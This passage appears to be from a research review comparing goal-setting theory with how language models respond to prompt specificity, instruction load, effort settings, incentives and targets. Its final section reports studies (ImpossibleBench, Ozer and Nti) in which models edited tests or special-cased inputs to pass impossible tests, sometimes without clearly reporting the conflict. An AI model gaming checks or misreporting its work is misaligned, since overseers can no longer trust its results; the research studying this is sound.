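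To study updates, Yang, Shi and colleagues compared three versions each of GPT-4o and Llama 3. When a prompt left a requirement out, the share of answers meeting it fell by more than 20% in 5.9% of cases, almost twice the rate for stated requirements. In the published version (2026), they summarise this as underspecified prompts being twice as likely to regress when the model or prompt changes. One GPT-4o update made answers 48% less likely to be easy to skim when the prompt didn't ask for that. Large losses were still uncommon. The comparison may understate the benefit of stating a requirement, because models met unstated requirements less often to begin with, which left less room for a fall.

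Developers may not notice such a loss. If a requirement matters for a fraction r of inputs and the model violates it in a fraction v of those, the number of answers someone must read to have a 95% chance of seeing a violation is

N = log(0.05) / log(1 − rv)

If a requirement matters for 20% of inputs and the model violates it in half of those cases, N is about 29, assuming the reader recognises every violation.

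Stating every requirement in the prompt only partly solves the problem. Models met 98.7% of requirements on average when the prompt stated only one, but when it stated 19, the figure fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama.

### Instructions spread over a conversation

Users often begin with a vague request and add details later. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models perform as well this way as when they receive all the same details in a single prompt.

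They split complete instructions into pieces they call shards. One school maths problem, for instance, became an opening request to work out a friend's profit on a house, followed by separate messages about the purchase price, the repairs and the rise in value. Another model played the user and revealed at most one shard per turn. They tested 15 models on six tasks, including coding, database queries and summaries, with ten runs for each instruction.

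For each instruction, Laban and colleagues defined two measures from the ten scores:

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude describes how well a model does in its best runs, and unreliability describes the gap between its good and bad runs. Besides the original instruction and the gradual conversation, they used a control in which the model received all the shards at once as a list. Averaging their results over the 15 models gives:

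| | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 76 | 24 |
| All shards in one message | 75 | 26 |
| One shard per turn | 65 | 50 |

Delivering the shards over several turns cut scores by 39% on average. Unreliability rose by 112%, while aptitude fell by about 16%. The control rules out information lost in splitting the instruction as the cause, because average scores with the list of shards were 95.1% of those with the original instruction.

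The definitions exaggerate the contrast between those last two figures. In four of the six tasks, every run scored either 0 or 100. With the usual method of interpolating percentiles, ten such scores give these values:

| Successful runs out of ten | Average score | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 9 | 90 | 100 | 10 |
| 8 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
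| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

When a model goes from ten successes in ten attempts to eight, unreliability rises from 0 to 100 and aptitude does not change. A further fall to two changes neither measure. The results therefore show that a model which failed in conversation could usually still solve the same problem in at least a few of its ten attempts, but they do not show that models lost only a little ability.

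The simulated user chose the order of the shards and rephrased them slightly, so the conversations also varied in ways that single messages did not. The unreliability in the last row of the first table therefore includes some variance from wording. This may help explain why unreliability was still about 30 points when Laban and colleagues set the temperature to zero, although they attribute it to small early differences that grow over the conversation.

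Two further tests separate the effect of missing information from that of the model's own earlier answers. In one, the user restated every shard at the end of the conversation and asked the model to try again. In the other, the user repeated all the earlier shards at every turn. Both raised scores, but not to the level achieved with a single complete message. By the end of both tests, the model had the whole instruction, but also its earlier attempts. Laban and colleagues found that models tend to answer too soon, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then build on those answers when the missing details arrive.

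Splitting each of 31 longer instructions over just two turns raised GPT-4o's unreliability from 19 to 49. Laban and colleagues conclude that the number of pieces matters little after that, but GPT-4o's unreliability kept rising, reaching 71 with eight pieces. GPT-4o-mini's levelled off after three.

The scoring favored the conversations, since the model received credit for its best answer at any turn. But the simulated user never objected to a wrong assumption during the conversation, which a real user might do.

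Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, emphasise this passivity. They found the same loss in newer models, including GPT-5.2, and argue that a model without full instructions falls back on what an "average user" would want, which is the default interpretation applied one turn at a time. They also argue that larger models do not help, citing a constant loss of about 60% in Laban and colleagues' data. The loss was actually about 39%, so 60% seems to be the share of performance the models kept, but the loss was similar for weak and strong models.

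Liu and colleagues go further and argue that better training alone cannot close the gap, because the context does not contain the missing information. The information is missing in the early turns, but by the last turn the user has revealed every shard. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes training five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to wait until the instructions were complete, then answer as they would have answered a single full message. It reports that this largely closed the gap for conversations that begin with incomplete instructions, which is evidence against Liu and colleagues' claim.

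The effect of spreading a question over several turns also depends on whether the model retrieves documents first. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) applied the same two measures, aptitude and unreliability, to question answering with ten models. When the models answered from memory, using several turns lowered aptitude and left unreliability unchanged. When they retrieved documents first, aptitude held steady and unreliability rose for all ten, by 5.1 to 7.8 points in one of the retrieval settings.

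## What models do with many specific instructions

The first of Locke and Latham's four mechanisms is direction, which means that a goal turns people's attention and effort toward what serves it and away from everything else. In *Goal-guided learning from text*, Rothkopf and Billington (1979) used inspection times and eye movements to study how goals guide reading. According to Locke and Latham's 2002 review, students with specific learning goals paid more attention to passages relevant to those goals and learned them better than other passages. The review also describes an experiment by Locke and Bryan (1969) in which people got feedback on several aspects of their driving but improved only on those for which they had goals.

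If direction has a counterpart in language models, a prompt should improve the aspects of the output it specifies and leave the rest unchanged or even worse.

### Attention in people and in networks

An instruction in a prompt changes which tokens are likely to come next, partly through a calculation that engineers call attention. For each token, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To update token i, it compares that token's query with the keys of token i and all the tokens before it. The softmax turns these comparisons into weights:

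wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

Here qᵢ·kⱼ measures how well the query of token i matches the key of token j, and d is the length of the lists. The network then adds up the values of these tokens, each multiplied by its weight. It does this many times in parallel in each layer. If a user asks the model to find spelling errors, the tokens of that request may get large weights when the network processes a misspelt word, and their values then affect the scores for the next token.

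Attention in a language model has little in common with human attention except the name. A reader looks at one passage at a time, so spending longer on it leaves less time for the others. A network processes every token in the prompt, relevant or not, and many of its attention weights link tokens, such as a pronoun and its noun. A large weight doesn't prove that a token affected the answer, because the token's value vector may contribute almost nothing. If a student and a model both respond more to relevant passages, the causes may still be quite different.

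Attention weights add up to 1, so a larger weight on one token leaves less for the others. Suppose that one token's scaled match is 5 points higher than that of every other token. It gets 60% of the weight among 100 tokens, but only 13% among 1,000. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) cites a consistent result from Gong and Zhang, who trained small networks to say whether each item in a sequence matched the one n steps earlier. Attention spread more widely as n grew. This dilution could help explain why long lists of instructions cause trouble. However, a trained network can offset it by producing larger matches, and results from small networks on one memory task are weak evidence about chatbots.

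There is better evidence that models sometimes fail to use instructions already in their context. Kutomanov describes a test called MMMT-IF, in which up to six formatting requirements accumulated over a conversation. Repeating them all at the end added no new information, but it raised the share of requirements that models met by an average of 22.3 percentage points.

### Three meanings of "more specific"

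A user can make a prompt such as "Write a short summary of this report for the board" more specific in at least three ways.

| What the user adds | New prompt |
|---|---|
| A narrower standard | "Write a summary of this report for the board in 100 to 120 words." |
| Information about the task | "Write a short summary of this report for the board, which meets on Friday to decide whether to close the Leeds warehouse." |
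| More requirements | "Write a short summary of this report for the board. Give all costs in euros, avoid abbreviations, mention the staff survey and end with a recommendation." |

Locke's prediction is about the narrower standard. The original prompt was already for a short summary, and the new one narrows what counts as short. If summaries from the original prompt ranged from 80 to 250 words, summaries from the new one should vary less in length.

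Information about Friday's meeting makes an acceptable summary easier to write without changing what the board would accept. The summaries may become more alike because more of them discuss the warehouse, or they may simply become better.

The four requirements are closer to four additional goals. Each excludes some summaries that the original prompt allowed, but also gives the model another way to fail. The task therefore becomes more difficult as well as more specific, whereas the theory's prediction is about specificity alone. Narrowing a single standard too far can also add difficulty, since "exactly 113 words" is harder to achieve than "100 to 120 words".

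Some results on prompts conflict because adding information, narrowing the standard and adding requirements are treated as the same change. Kumar's model solution mainly added information about the task, and agreement between runs was lower with it. The rubric was meant to narrow the standard. Yang, Shi and colleagues added requirements, and models met a smaller share of them as the list grew.

### Compliance as requirements accumulate

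Suppose a model meets each requirement in 95% of runs, and failing one doesn't affect its chance of failing another. The probability P of meeting all k requirements is then 0.95ᵏ. If a run scores 1 for meeting all of them and 0 otherwise, the variance of that score is P(1 − P).

| Requirements | Chance of meeting all of them | Variance of the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0.05 |
| 5 | 77% | 0.18 |
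| 14 | 49% | 0.25 |
| 40 | 13% | 0.11 |
| 80 | 2% | 0.02 |

Adding requirements at first makes success less predictable, but with enough of them, failure becomes almost certain. Extra requirements can therefore increase variance between runs even if every instruction is perfectly clear.

*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) measured how often five models met every rule in a list. The models wrote short essays with 10 to 160 rules to follow, most of which required or banned a particular word, and software checked the results. Each percentage below comes from 160 essays.

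| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 83% | 31% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 59% | 12% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 73% | 45% | 10% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 59% | 35% | 9% | 1% |

No essay met all the rules when there were 120 or 160, but the models could still have followed most of them. As the previous table shows, a model that follows each of 80 rules 95% of the time will almost never follow all 80 at once.

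*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models with 36 kinds of constraint, such as using a set number of paragraphs or never repeating a word. Each prompt contained one to 12 constraints. On average, the models met 71% of constraints when there was one and 41% when there were eight, but they met all eight in only 5.7% of answers. The table gives results over all the prompts for five of the models.

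| Model | Constraints met | Answers that met every constraint | Number of constraints at which fewer than half of answers met them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 64% | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67% | 50% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42% | 39% | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22% | 22% | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 46% | 12% | 2 |

Vasileva attributes the collapse to the success rates for individual constraints multiplying together, because failures on different constraints were almost unrelated within an answer. That can't be the whole explanation, since eight unrelated constraints that are each met 41% of the time would all be met in only 0.08% of answers, far below the observed 5.7%. Part of the gap arises because the average combines strong and weak models, and the strong ones account for most of the complete successes.

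DeepSeek's two percentages are the same, which suggests that it often met either all the constraints or very few. Allowing longer outputs raised DeepSeek's limit in the last column from three constraints to five and moved Claude Opus 4.7 from tenth place to second. Some of the apparent limit on following instructions was therefore a limit on output length.

### Why the limit depends on the kind of instruction

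In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz et al. (2025) asked 20 models to write business reports containing up to 500 required words. With 500 words, the best model included 68% of them. In May 2026, Arize, which sells monitoring tools for AI applications, repeated the test with newer models and longer lists. It reported in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* that GPT-5.5 included about 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half the words on a list of 5,000, and DeepSeek V4 Pro missed nearly half on a list of 2,000.

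GPT-5.5 could manage thousands of instructions in Arize's test but only about six in Vasileva's, partly because the tests count success differently. Arize counted the share of required words included, so a report could score 99% on 5,000 words and still lack 50 of them. The instructions also differed. A model only has to include a required word once, but to avoid repeating any word it has to take account of everything it has written. In Vasileva's results, the models obeyed a ban on a word 90% of the time, included required words 80% of the time, wrote the required number of paragraphs 40% of the time, and avoided repeating any word 28% of the time.

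The number of instructions is a poor measure of how much a prompt demands. Kutomanov tried to define a standard unit for this demand by having GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, replace certain words in meaningless text with other words. The model could handle 37 or 38 replacement rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly, but only 18 or 19 when every word needed replacing.

Vasileva notes that a limit of five or six constraints resembles the limit of human working memory, which psychologists put at about four to seven items, but does not claim that people and models share a mechanism. Arize's results suggest that the resemblance is a coincidence, because the limit for one of the same models varies by a factor of hundreds when the instructions change.

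Long lists of requirements may also contradict one another. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, identify such conflicts as an important reason why performance falls when developers add instructions. Conflict cannot explain the decline Vasileva found, because Vasileva removed incompatible combinations before testing. These made up about 32% of the random combinations of four constraints and about 98% of those with 12. Conflicts may be less common in ordinary prompts, because Vasileva used only constraints that software could check, and many of these fix exact features of the same text, such as its number of words or sentences.

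### Consistency and neglected parts of the task

Jaroslawicz and colleagues also measured how much accuracy varied among five reports for each number of required words. As the number of words increased, the spread grew steadily for the most accurate models, peaked between 150 and 300 words for models in the middle, and fell almost from the start for the weakest. A model that includes nearly all the words, or very few, has little room to vary, so the spread should be largest in between. The five reports generally used different selections of words, so some of the spread came from the lists and not from repeated runs.

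Vasileva's results suggest that the run-to-run part of the variance may be fairly small. Three models each made five attempts at every prompt, and an attempt succeeded only if it met every constraint. The five texts were almost always different, but the extra attempts produced only about two-fifths of the improvement expected from independent attempts. The same prompts tended to fail each time. A long list of requirements can therefore make a model fail consistently, which lowers run-to-run variance without helping the user.

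Locke and Bryan's drivers did not improve on things they had no goals for. Models sometimes do worse on the parts of a task that a list of instructions leaves out, but the evidence is mixed. Jaroslawicz and colleagues found that most models' reports stayed about as coherent as the list of required words grew, though OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were exceptions. With 500 required words, o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens, so roughly every third word had to come from the list. Kutomanov describes an experiment by Mittal in which adding a requirement about the form of the answer cut one model's accuracy on school maths problems from 93% to 27%.

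A loss of this kind may happen because the requirement changes the text from which the model computes its next token. If a format leaves no room for intermediate steps, for example, the model has to answer without first working through the problem. The result looks like direction, since the model does what the prompt specifies at the expense of the rest, but the cause would be different.

### More information about a programming task

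In *More Than a Score*, Zi, Menon and Guha (2025) varied how much information a programming prompt contained but judged every program by the same hidden tests. Their method, PartialOrderEval, starts with a detailed description that GPT-4.1 wrote from a correct solution. Another model condensed this description into summaries of 10 to 200 words. The researchers made further versions by removing paragraphs or blocks of sentences. The shortest prompt contained only the opening line of the function and any necessary supporting code.

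The table shows the share of problems that Qwen2.5-Coder-14B solved.

| Problems | Benchmark's original prompt | Summary | Full description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python functions (HumanEval) | 87% | 92% (200 words) | 86% |
| Ordinary C++ (ParEval) | 80% | 90% (150 words) | 98% |
| Parallel C++ (ParEval) | 67% | 80% (200 words) | 97% |

With no description, the model solved 28% of the Python problems and 48% of the parallel ones. The first 50 words of description raised the Python score to 80%, which was most of its gain, while the C++ score kept rising with much longer descriptions.

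The scores for the full C++ descriptions are somewhat inflated. Zi and colleagues edited or regenerated 19 of the 60 parallel descriptions and six of the 60 ordinary ones because the same model had not solved the problems reliably enough with the first versions. The descriptions also came from the solutions, so they included much of the method for solving each problem as well as what the program should do.

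Zi and colleagues suggest that the small drop between the 200-word summary and the full Python description, ten of 164 problems, may reflect redundancy or overload. Each problem had only one 200-word summary and one answer to it, so another summary of the same length might have scored differently.

Zi and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 label the contents of the summaries to see which details mattered. Nearly all the summaries stated the program's goal. Longer summaries more often described the inputs and outputs, the program's main behaviour, unusual cases and the steps of the solution. Mentions of particular algorithms and data structures increased less. The details that became more common may plausibly have helped, but a longer summary tends to contain more of everything. The researchers did not test which kinds of detail the model needed by removing one kind at a time.

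The experiment also doesn't show whether more information makes a model more consistent, because the model answered each prompt once, with random sampling switched off.

### Criteria that affect one another

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that adding criteria to a rubric often changes a model's verdicts on the existing criteria. Its tests compared a model's verdicts on criteria in separate requests with its verdicts on the same criteria in one combined request.

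On a set of medical conversations, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways for 88.7% of individual criteria, but all its verdicts matched for only 36% of conversations. These figures are roughly consistent, since if a conversation had ten criteria and each verdict had an independent 11.3% chance of changing, about 30% of conversations would have no changes.

The difference between separate and combined scores grew with the number of criteria. When Qwen3-32B scored answers to scientific questions from 0 to 4, the difference averaged 0.20 points with two criteria and 0.36 points with eight. Changing the order of the criteria also changed scores, and all of Qwen3-14B's scores for an answer stayed the same in only 26% of cases.

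Repeated evaluations of the same request agreed at least 98% of the time, so random variation between runs explains little of this. High agreement was almost guaranteed if the repeats always chose the most likely token, as the paper's other evaluations did. A teacher who ran one rubric many times would see consistent marks, with no sign that adding or moving a criterion would change them.

The model's attention mechanism may contribute to this interference. In ten examples, Qwen3-14B put 17% of its attention weight on its analysis of the first criterion while writing its analysis of the second. The researchers then trained the model to reproduce, in a combined request, the judgements it made when it assessed each criterion separately. After training, the share of attention on the first analysis fell to 5%, and the scores became more consistent. The training could have changed other things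 too, so this doesn't prove that the attention weights caused the interference.

Judging each criterion separately avoids the problem, but it does not always bring a model's verdicts closer to those of a stronger model. On the medical conversations, Qwen3-32B agreed with GPT-4.1 on 83.0% of criteria when it judged them separately and 81.5% when it judged them together. The smaller Qwen3-8B agreed more often when it judged them together (77.3%) than when it judged them separately (72.9%). Seeing the other criteria may sometimes help a weaker model recognize what to look for.

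## Whether a harder goal makes a model try harder

People tend to work harder when their goals are harder. Locke and Latham's 2002 review describes performance as rising roughly linearly with goal difficulty until people reach the limit of their ability or lose commitment to the goal. A typist who can type at most 70 words a minute might type about 50 with a goal of 50 and about 60 with a goal of 60. With a goal of 90, the typist will level off near 70, or slow down after giving up.

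Harder goals can raise performance only if people with easier goals hold back effort. They often do, because effort is tiring and takes time from other things. Kuljanin's students with the easy target of 800 points were an exception, since they went far past it. A harder goal could affect a language model in the same way only if the model also performed below its ability when given an easier one.

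### What a model can do more of

A language model does roughly the same amount of calculation for every token. Each token passes through the same number of layers whether the prompt says "do your best" or "score 1,700". The total is therefore about

computation = number of tokens × computation per token

and the wording of a prompt mainly changes the number of tokens. A model can write more reasoning before it answers, call more tools, or make more attempts before it stops. Goal-setting theory separates effort from persistence, but the two are hard to tell apart in a model, because the only way for it to work harder is to generate more text.

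Many reasoning models have an effort setting that controls how much they write before answering. Whether writing more improves the answers, and by how much, depends heavily on the model and the task. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), the small open model GPT-OSS-20B answered 160 questions at low and high effort. Its overall accuracy rose only from 82.5% at low effort to 86.3% at high effort, but on the third of the questions that people found hardest, it rose from 53.8% to 69.2%.

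The gain can also be very large or absent. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026) tests scientific judgement with an error score, so lower is better. A Claude Opus model's score was 2.9 times better at the "high" setting than at its default, and 28 times better at "xhigh". Its median output grew from 5,100 tokens at "high" to 47,000 at "xhigh". Three other models showed no detectable change when they had more room to reason. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests how well agents organise scattered information, higher effort made GPT-5.6 Terra use 12% more tokens and changed its score by −1.0 points (95% confidence interval −3.0 to +0.7).

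Extra reasoning can do harm when it uses up a limited number of steps. *CLASHarness* (2026) reports that raising effort from low to high improved five of ten models on computer tasks, left four unchanged and cut Gemini 3.5 Flash's success rate from 13.5% to 3.0%. Gemini kept repeating its reasoning and reached its 20-step limit in 91.9% of its failures. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) also found that the maximum setting sometimes lowered accuracy, and the ReasonBENCH experiments found no reliable gain in scores or consistency.

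An effort setting tells the model how much work to do, while a goal states what to achieve, so a goal would have to change the amount of work indirectly. Training can link words in a prompt to the amount of work a model does. *e1* (2025) trained a model so that a higher effort number in the prompt led to more tokens and higher accuracy on mathematics problems. The model also wrote more on harder problems at the same effort level. This does not show whether an ordinary chatbot responds to an ordinary goal in the same way.

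### Comparing a model with its own abilities

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, looked for ability that models have but do not use. They define goal-directedness as

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

A model that acts at random scores 0, and one that uses everything it can do scores 1, even if its abilities are poor.

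In one task, the model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. Each block was between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model could measure it as often as it liked. Each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. For an 8 cm block, one reading is typically off by about 0.8 cm, the average of four readings by 0.4 cm, and the average of 16 by 0.2 cm. Each further measurement therefore helps less than the one before. The number of measurements a model takes indicates how much work it does before settling for an answer.

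To find out what a model could achieve, Everitt and colleagues first asked it only to estimate the height of a block and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 tower-building decisions with errors of that size. With five blocks, a random pair is 15 cm high on average and the two tallest together are 17.5 cm. If a model could average 17.3 cm despite its measuring errors, but its towers actually average 16.5 cm, its goal-directedness is (16.5 − 15) / (17.3 − 15), or about 0.65.

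The tests covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and most scored below 1, or full goal-directedness, on this task. All of them took fewer measurements per block when building a tower than when they only had to estimate height. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block, then took only one. The models did better when they knew the heights and only had to divide the blocks into two equal towers, and several reached full goal-directedness on that task.

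Everitt and colleagues also added a sentence to Gemini 2.0 Flash's instructions for the tallest-tower task. Telling it to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter, "so why bother", made them worse. Both effects were largest with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model built towers well below what its measuring ability allowed.

Instruction following is a simpler explanation for this than motivation. Telling a model that the answer doesn't matter implies that accuracy is unnecessary, so a model that follows instructions should take fewer measurements. Neither the encouraging sentence nor the discouraging one set a level of performance, so the experiment tested encouragement rather than goal difficulty. Everitt and colleagues also point out that developers may have trained models to keep their outputs short, which would produce the same shortfall.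 They left out reasoning models because these often invented the results of their own actions, and the models they tested are now old.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that comparing a model with an ideal version of itself is also a problem when the goal is impossible. In the formula above, the denominator is zero and the measure is undefined if full use of the model's abilities would do no better than chance.

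In a later study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied the difficulty of the task while keeping the goal the same. GPT-OSS-20B had to find its way to a marked square in grids of different sizes, with more or fewer walls. As the grids got larger and more maze-like, the model chose the best move less often and its choices varied more between runs. Since every prompt asked for the same thing, the study provides no evidence about the effect of harder goals.

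Arghal and colleagues also placed a key in some grids that had no door to unlock. The model picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Evidently, an object that is usually useful for reaching a goal can lead a model to make mistakes even when the stated goal doesn't require it.

### Offers of money, pressure and emotional appeals

Since 2023, some users have promised chatbots tips or threatened them, hoping for better answers. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) tested offers of money on eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers, solving small Sudoku puzzles and counting the zeros in a table. They gave each task to 23 models 20 times under each of five prompts.

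| Prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No mention of payment | 68.5% |
| No payment for correct answers | 68.1% |
| $0.50 for each correct answer | 68.6% |
| "You are a human participant", no payment | 68.6% |
| "You are a human participant", $0.50 for each correct answer | 68.6% |

Offering payment instead of ruling it out raised accuracy by half a percentage point. The paper's standard errors give a 95% confidence interval of about −1 to +2 points, so any average benefit was small. Some of the paper's p-values are above 1, which is impossible, but the coefficients and standard errors look reasonable. If each answer is scored 0 or 1, the effect size d is about 0.01, compared with 0.52 to 0.82 for goal difficulty in people.

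The average could be zero because some models improved and others got worse. But for most combinations of model and task, the difference was within 10 percentage points, or two answers out of 20. Chance alone would produce differences of that size. If a model's true accuracy was 50% under both prompts, the difference between two sets of 20 answers would have a standard deviation of about 16 points.

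Belotti and colleagues conclude that models have "no effort margin to adjust" and always do as much as their design allows. The amount of computation per token is roughly fixed, but effort settings show that the number of tokens can vary. Their experiment left little room for this variation because they had already set adjustable models to high effort and counted any answer over 2,048 tokens, including reasoning, as wrong. A model that wrote more in response to the offer of payment might therefore have scored lower. The paper gives token counts only for the prompt that did not mention payment, so it does not show whether the offer made the models reason for longer.

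Several tasks also had little room for improvement. The models got 100% of the additions right and scored 97.6% on another arithmetic task. All five prompts already asked the model to solve each task "as accurately as possible", which is a do-your-best goal. The offer added a reason to pursue that goal but didn't make the goal harder.

Emotional wording has had less consistent effects. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) found that fixed emotional openings usually changed average accuracy only slightly, and that the effect depended on the task, the model and the emotion. Patel and Liang (2026), in *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity*, reported more accurate answers after joyful or encouraging prompts, but also more sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. If encouragement makes a model agree more readily, it changes the style of the answer in addition to any effect on effort.

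Talk of pressure can change what a model writes. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave seven models a questionnaire about choosing between a smaller sum today and a larger one later. They used the choices to calculate a discount rate, which is higher for more impatient people. Telling a model in a new conversation that it was under pressure raised the rate 2.8-fold. When the same sentence came after the model had answered the questions once, the rate rose 12.6-fold. Ozer and Nti suggest that the models took the repeated question as a request for different answers. Responding to the conversation in this way would not make a model better at a task.

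### The goal-difficulty experiment

No published experiment appears to have raised a goal step by step for current models and measured whether their performance followed. Tests of length requirements, like some of Vasileva's, measure a model's control over its output rather than how well it performs, since a 500-word answer is not a better performance than a 300-word one. A target such as "get 90% of these right" is also a problem because the model usually can't see how many it has got right.

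A better task would have an open-ended score that software can calculate, such as the speed of a program, and would let the agent decide when to stop. Researchers could first run a pilot that asks for the fastest program possible, then set goals at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the results, plus one beyond the best result, much as Kuljanin did with students. Adding vague goals of similar difficulty, such as "a modest improvement" and "a very large improvement", would separate the effect of difficulty from that of specificity.

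The researchers would record tokens, tool calls, attempts and the final score. In half of the runs, they would fix the number of attempts. If a harder goal works only by making the agent try more often, its effect should mostly disappear in those runs. With 400 runs per goal, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.2. If scores are normally distributed, it could also detect a variance about 1.3 times as large under one goal as under another.

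An agent that stops as soon as it reaches its target will get better results with higher targets until it runs out of ability, just as a thermostat heats a room for longer at a higher setting. Better results with harder goals would therefore not by themselves show that the agent was more motivated.

### Models that deliver a requested score

An older kind of model comes closer to the human line because its designers built the target into its training. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) used the same type of network as a language model to play video games and control simulated robots. The network was trained on recordings of earlier attempts, with every step labelled with the return-to-go, the total reward still to come in that attempt. It learned to predict the next action from the return-to-go, the situation and the preceding steps.

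To use the model, a person enters the score they want. After each step t, the software subtracts the rewards so far:

return-to-go = requested score − (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₜ)

If the request is 100 points and the first moves earn 30, the model next receives a request for 70. Bayes' rule shows how the request affects its choice:

P(action | situation, return) = P(action | situation) × P(return | situation, action) / P(return | situation)

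The model is more likely to choose actions that were common in the recordings and that often led to the requested return. In a small demonstration, Chen and colleagues trained a network only on random walks through a set of connected points. When they asked for the highest possible return, it produced the shortest routes.

Requested and achieved scores rose together in every test and nearly matched in some, such as the game Pong. Asking for a high score also often worked better than simply imitating the recordings. On a scale where a professional player scores 100, the model averaged 267.5 on the game Breakout, compared with 138.9 for the same network without a requested score. On Qbert it did slightly worse, 15.4 against 17.3. Each average comes from only three training runs.

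A model's achieved return can rise with the requested return without matching it. *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (2024) says that the original Decision Transformer cannot match the two, and presents a version designed to reduce the gap. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that models conditioned on a requested return find the best strategy only when outcomes are nearly predictable or the request matches what the best strategy would earn.

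A harder goal can lower a model's performance if the high scores in its training recordings came from luck. Suppose one action always earns 5 points, while another earns 10 points a tenth of the time and nothing otherwise. Every 10 in the recordings came from the gamble, so a model that has learned from them correctly will gamble whenever it is asked for 10, and will average 1 point. When asked for 5, it takes the safe action and gets 5.

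Such a model could reproduce both predictions of goal-setting theory if the requested score is within the range of its recordings and the setting is predictable. Asking for a higher score gives a higher score, and asking for an exact score gives less varied scores than imitating every recorded attempt would. Nothing in the method corresponds to wanting the score or finding the work tiring. Most of the text that chatbots learn from has no score attached, so there is little reason to expect a prompt like "score 90%" to affect them as strongly.

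### Targets that cannot be met

People who can't reach a goal may give up, settle for less, or misreport the result. Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma studied misreporting in *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior* (2004), using word puzzles that participants scored themselves. People who missed a specific goal were more likely to overstate their results than people told to do their best, especially if they fell just short of the goal. This happened whether or not money was at stake.

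Programming tests allow a similar experiment on models. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests for existing programming tasks so that no program could both pass them and follow the written specification. Any pass involved a shortcut, such as editing the tests or writing a special rule for one input. On tasks based on real software bugs, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks when one expected result was wrong and 54% when the tests contradicted one another. On a set of shorter problems with one wrong result, it passed 2.9%.

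Dropping the target of passing all the tests from the prompt made little difference. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 cheated more than 85% of the time, whether they were told to follow the specification and pass all the tests or only to follow the specification. They could see which tests had failed and submit up to ten times, so the target remained obvious. Instructing them to stop and explain any faulty test cut the rates to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3.

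Models also cheated less when they had a legitimate way to give up. Zhong and colleagues let them flag a task for human attention and end the run, which cut GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory software tasks from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

Ozer and Nti ran a similar experiment on newer models. Each of 20 small programming tasks had four correct tests and one that contradicted the specification. Ozer and Nti told the agent to implement the specification and leave the test file alone, but also that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed. They counted an episode as cheating if the agent edited the tests or changed its program to pass the faulty one.

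| Model | Episodes with cheating | Cheating episodes in which the report clearly explained the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% | 29% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 69% | 36% |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 84% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 0% |

Pressure had a mixed effect. Among the three models that cheated in the main experiment, the cheating rate was 68% with no added pressure, 86% when the prompt described repeated failure and criticism, and 67% when it included a threat of shutdown. These separate comparisons were exploratory. The planned test, which combined the two kinds of pressure, was not significant after correction for multiple testing (p = .093).

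It is debatable whether all of this was cheating. No program could meet both goals in the instructions, and an agent that satisfied the tests had met one of them. When Ozer and Nti added a sentence saying that the specification took priority and that reporting a conflict was acceptable, none of the seven models cheated in 280 further episodes. Much of the behaviour therefore seems to have depended on how the models ranked the two goals.

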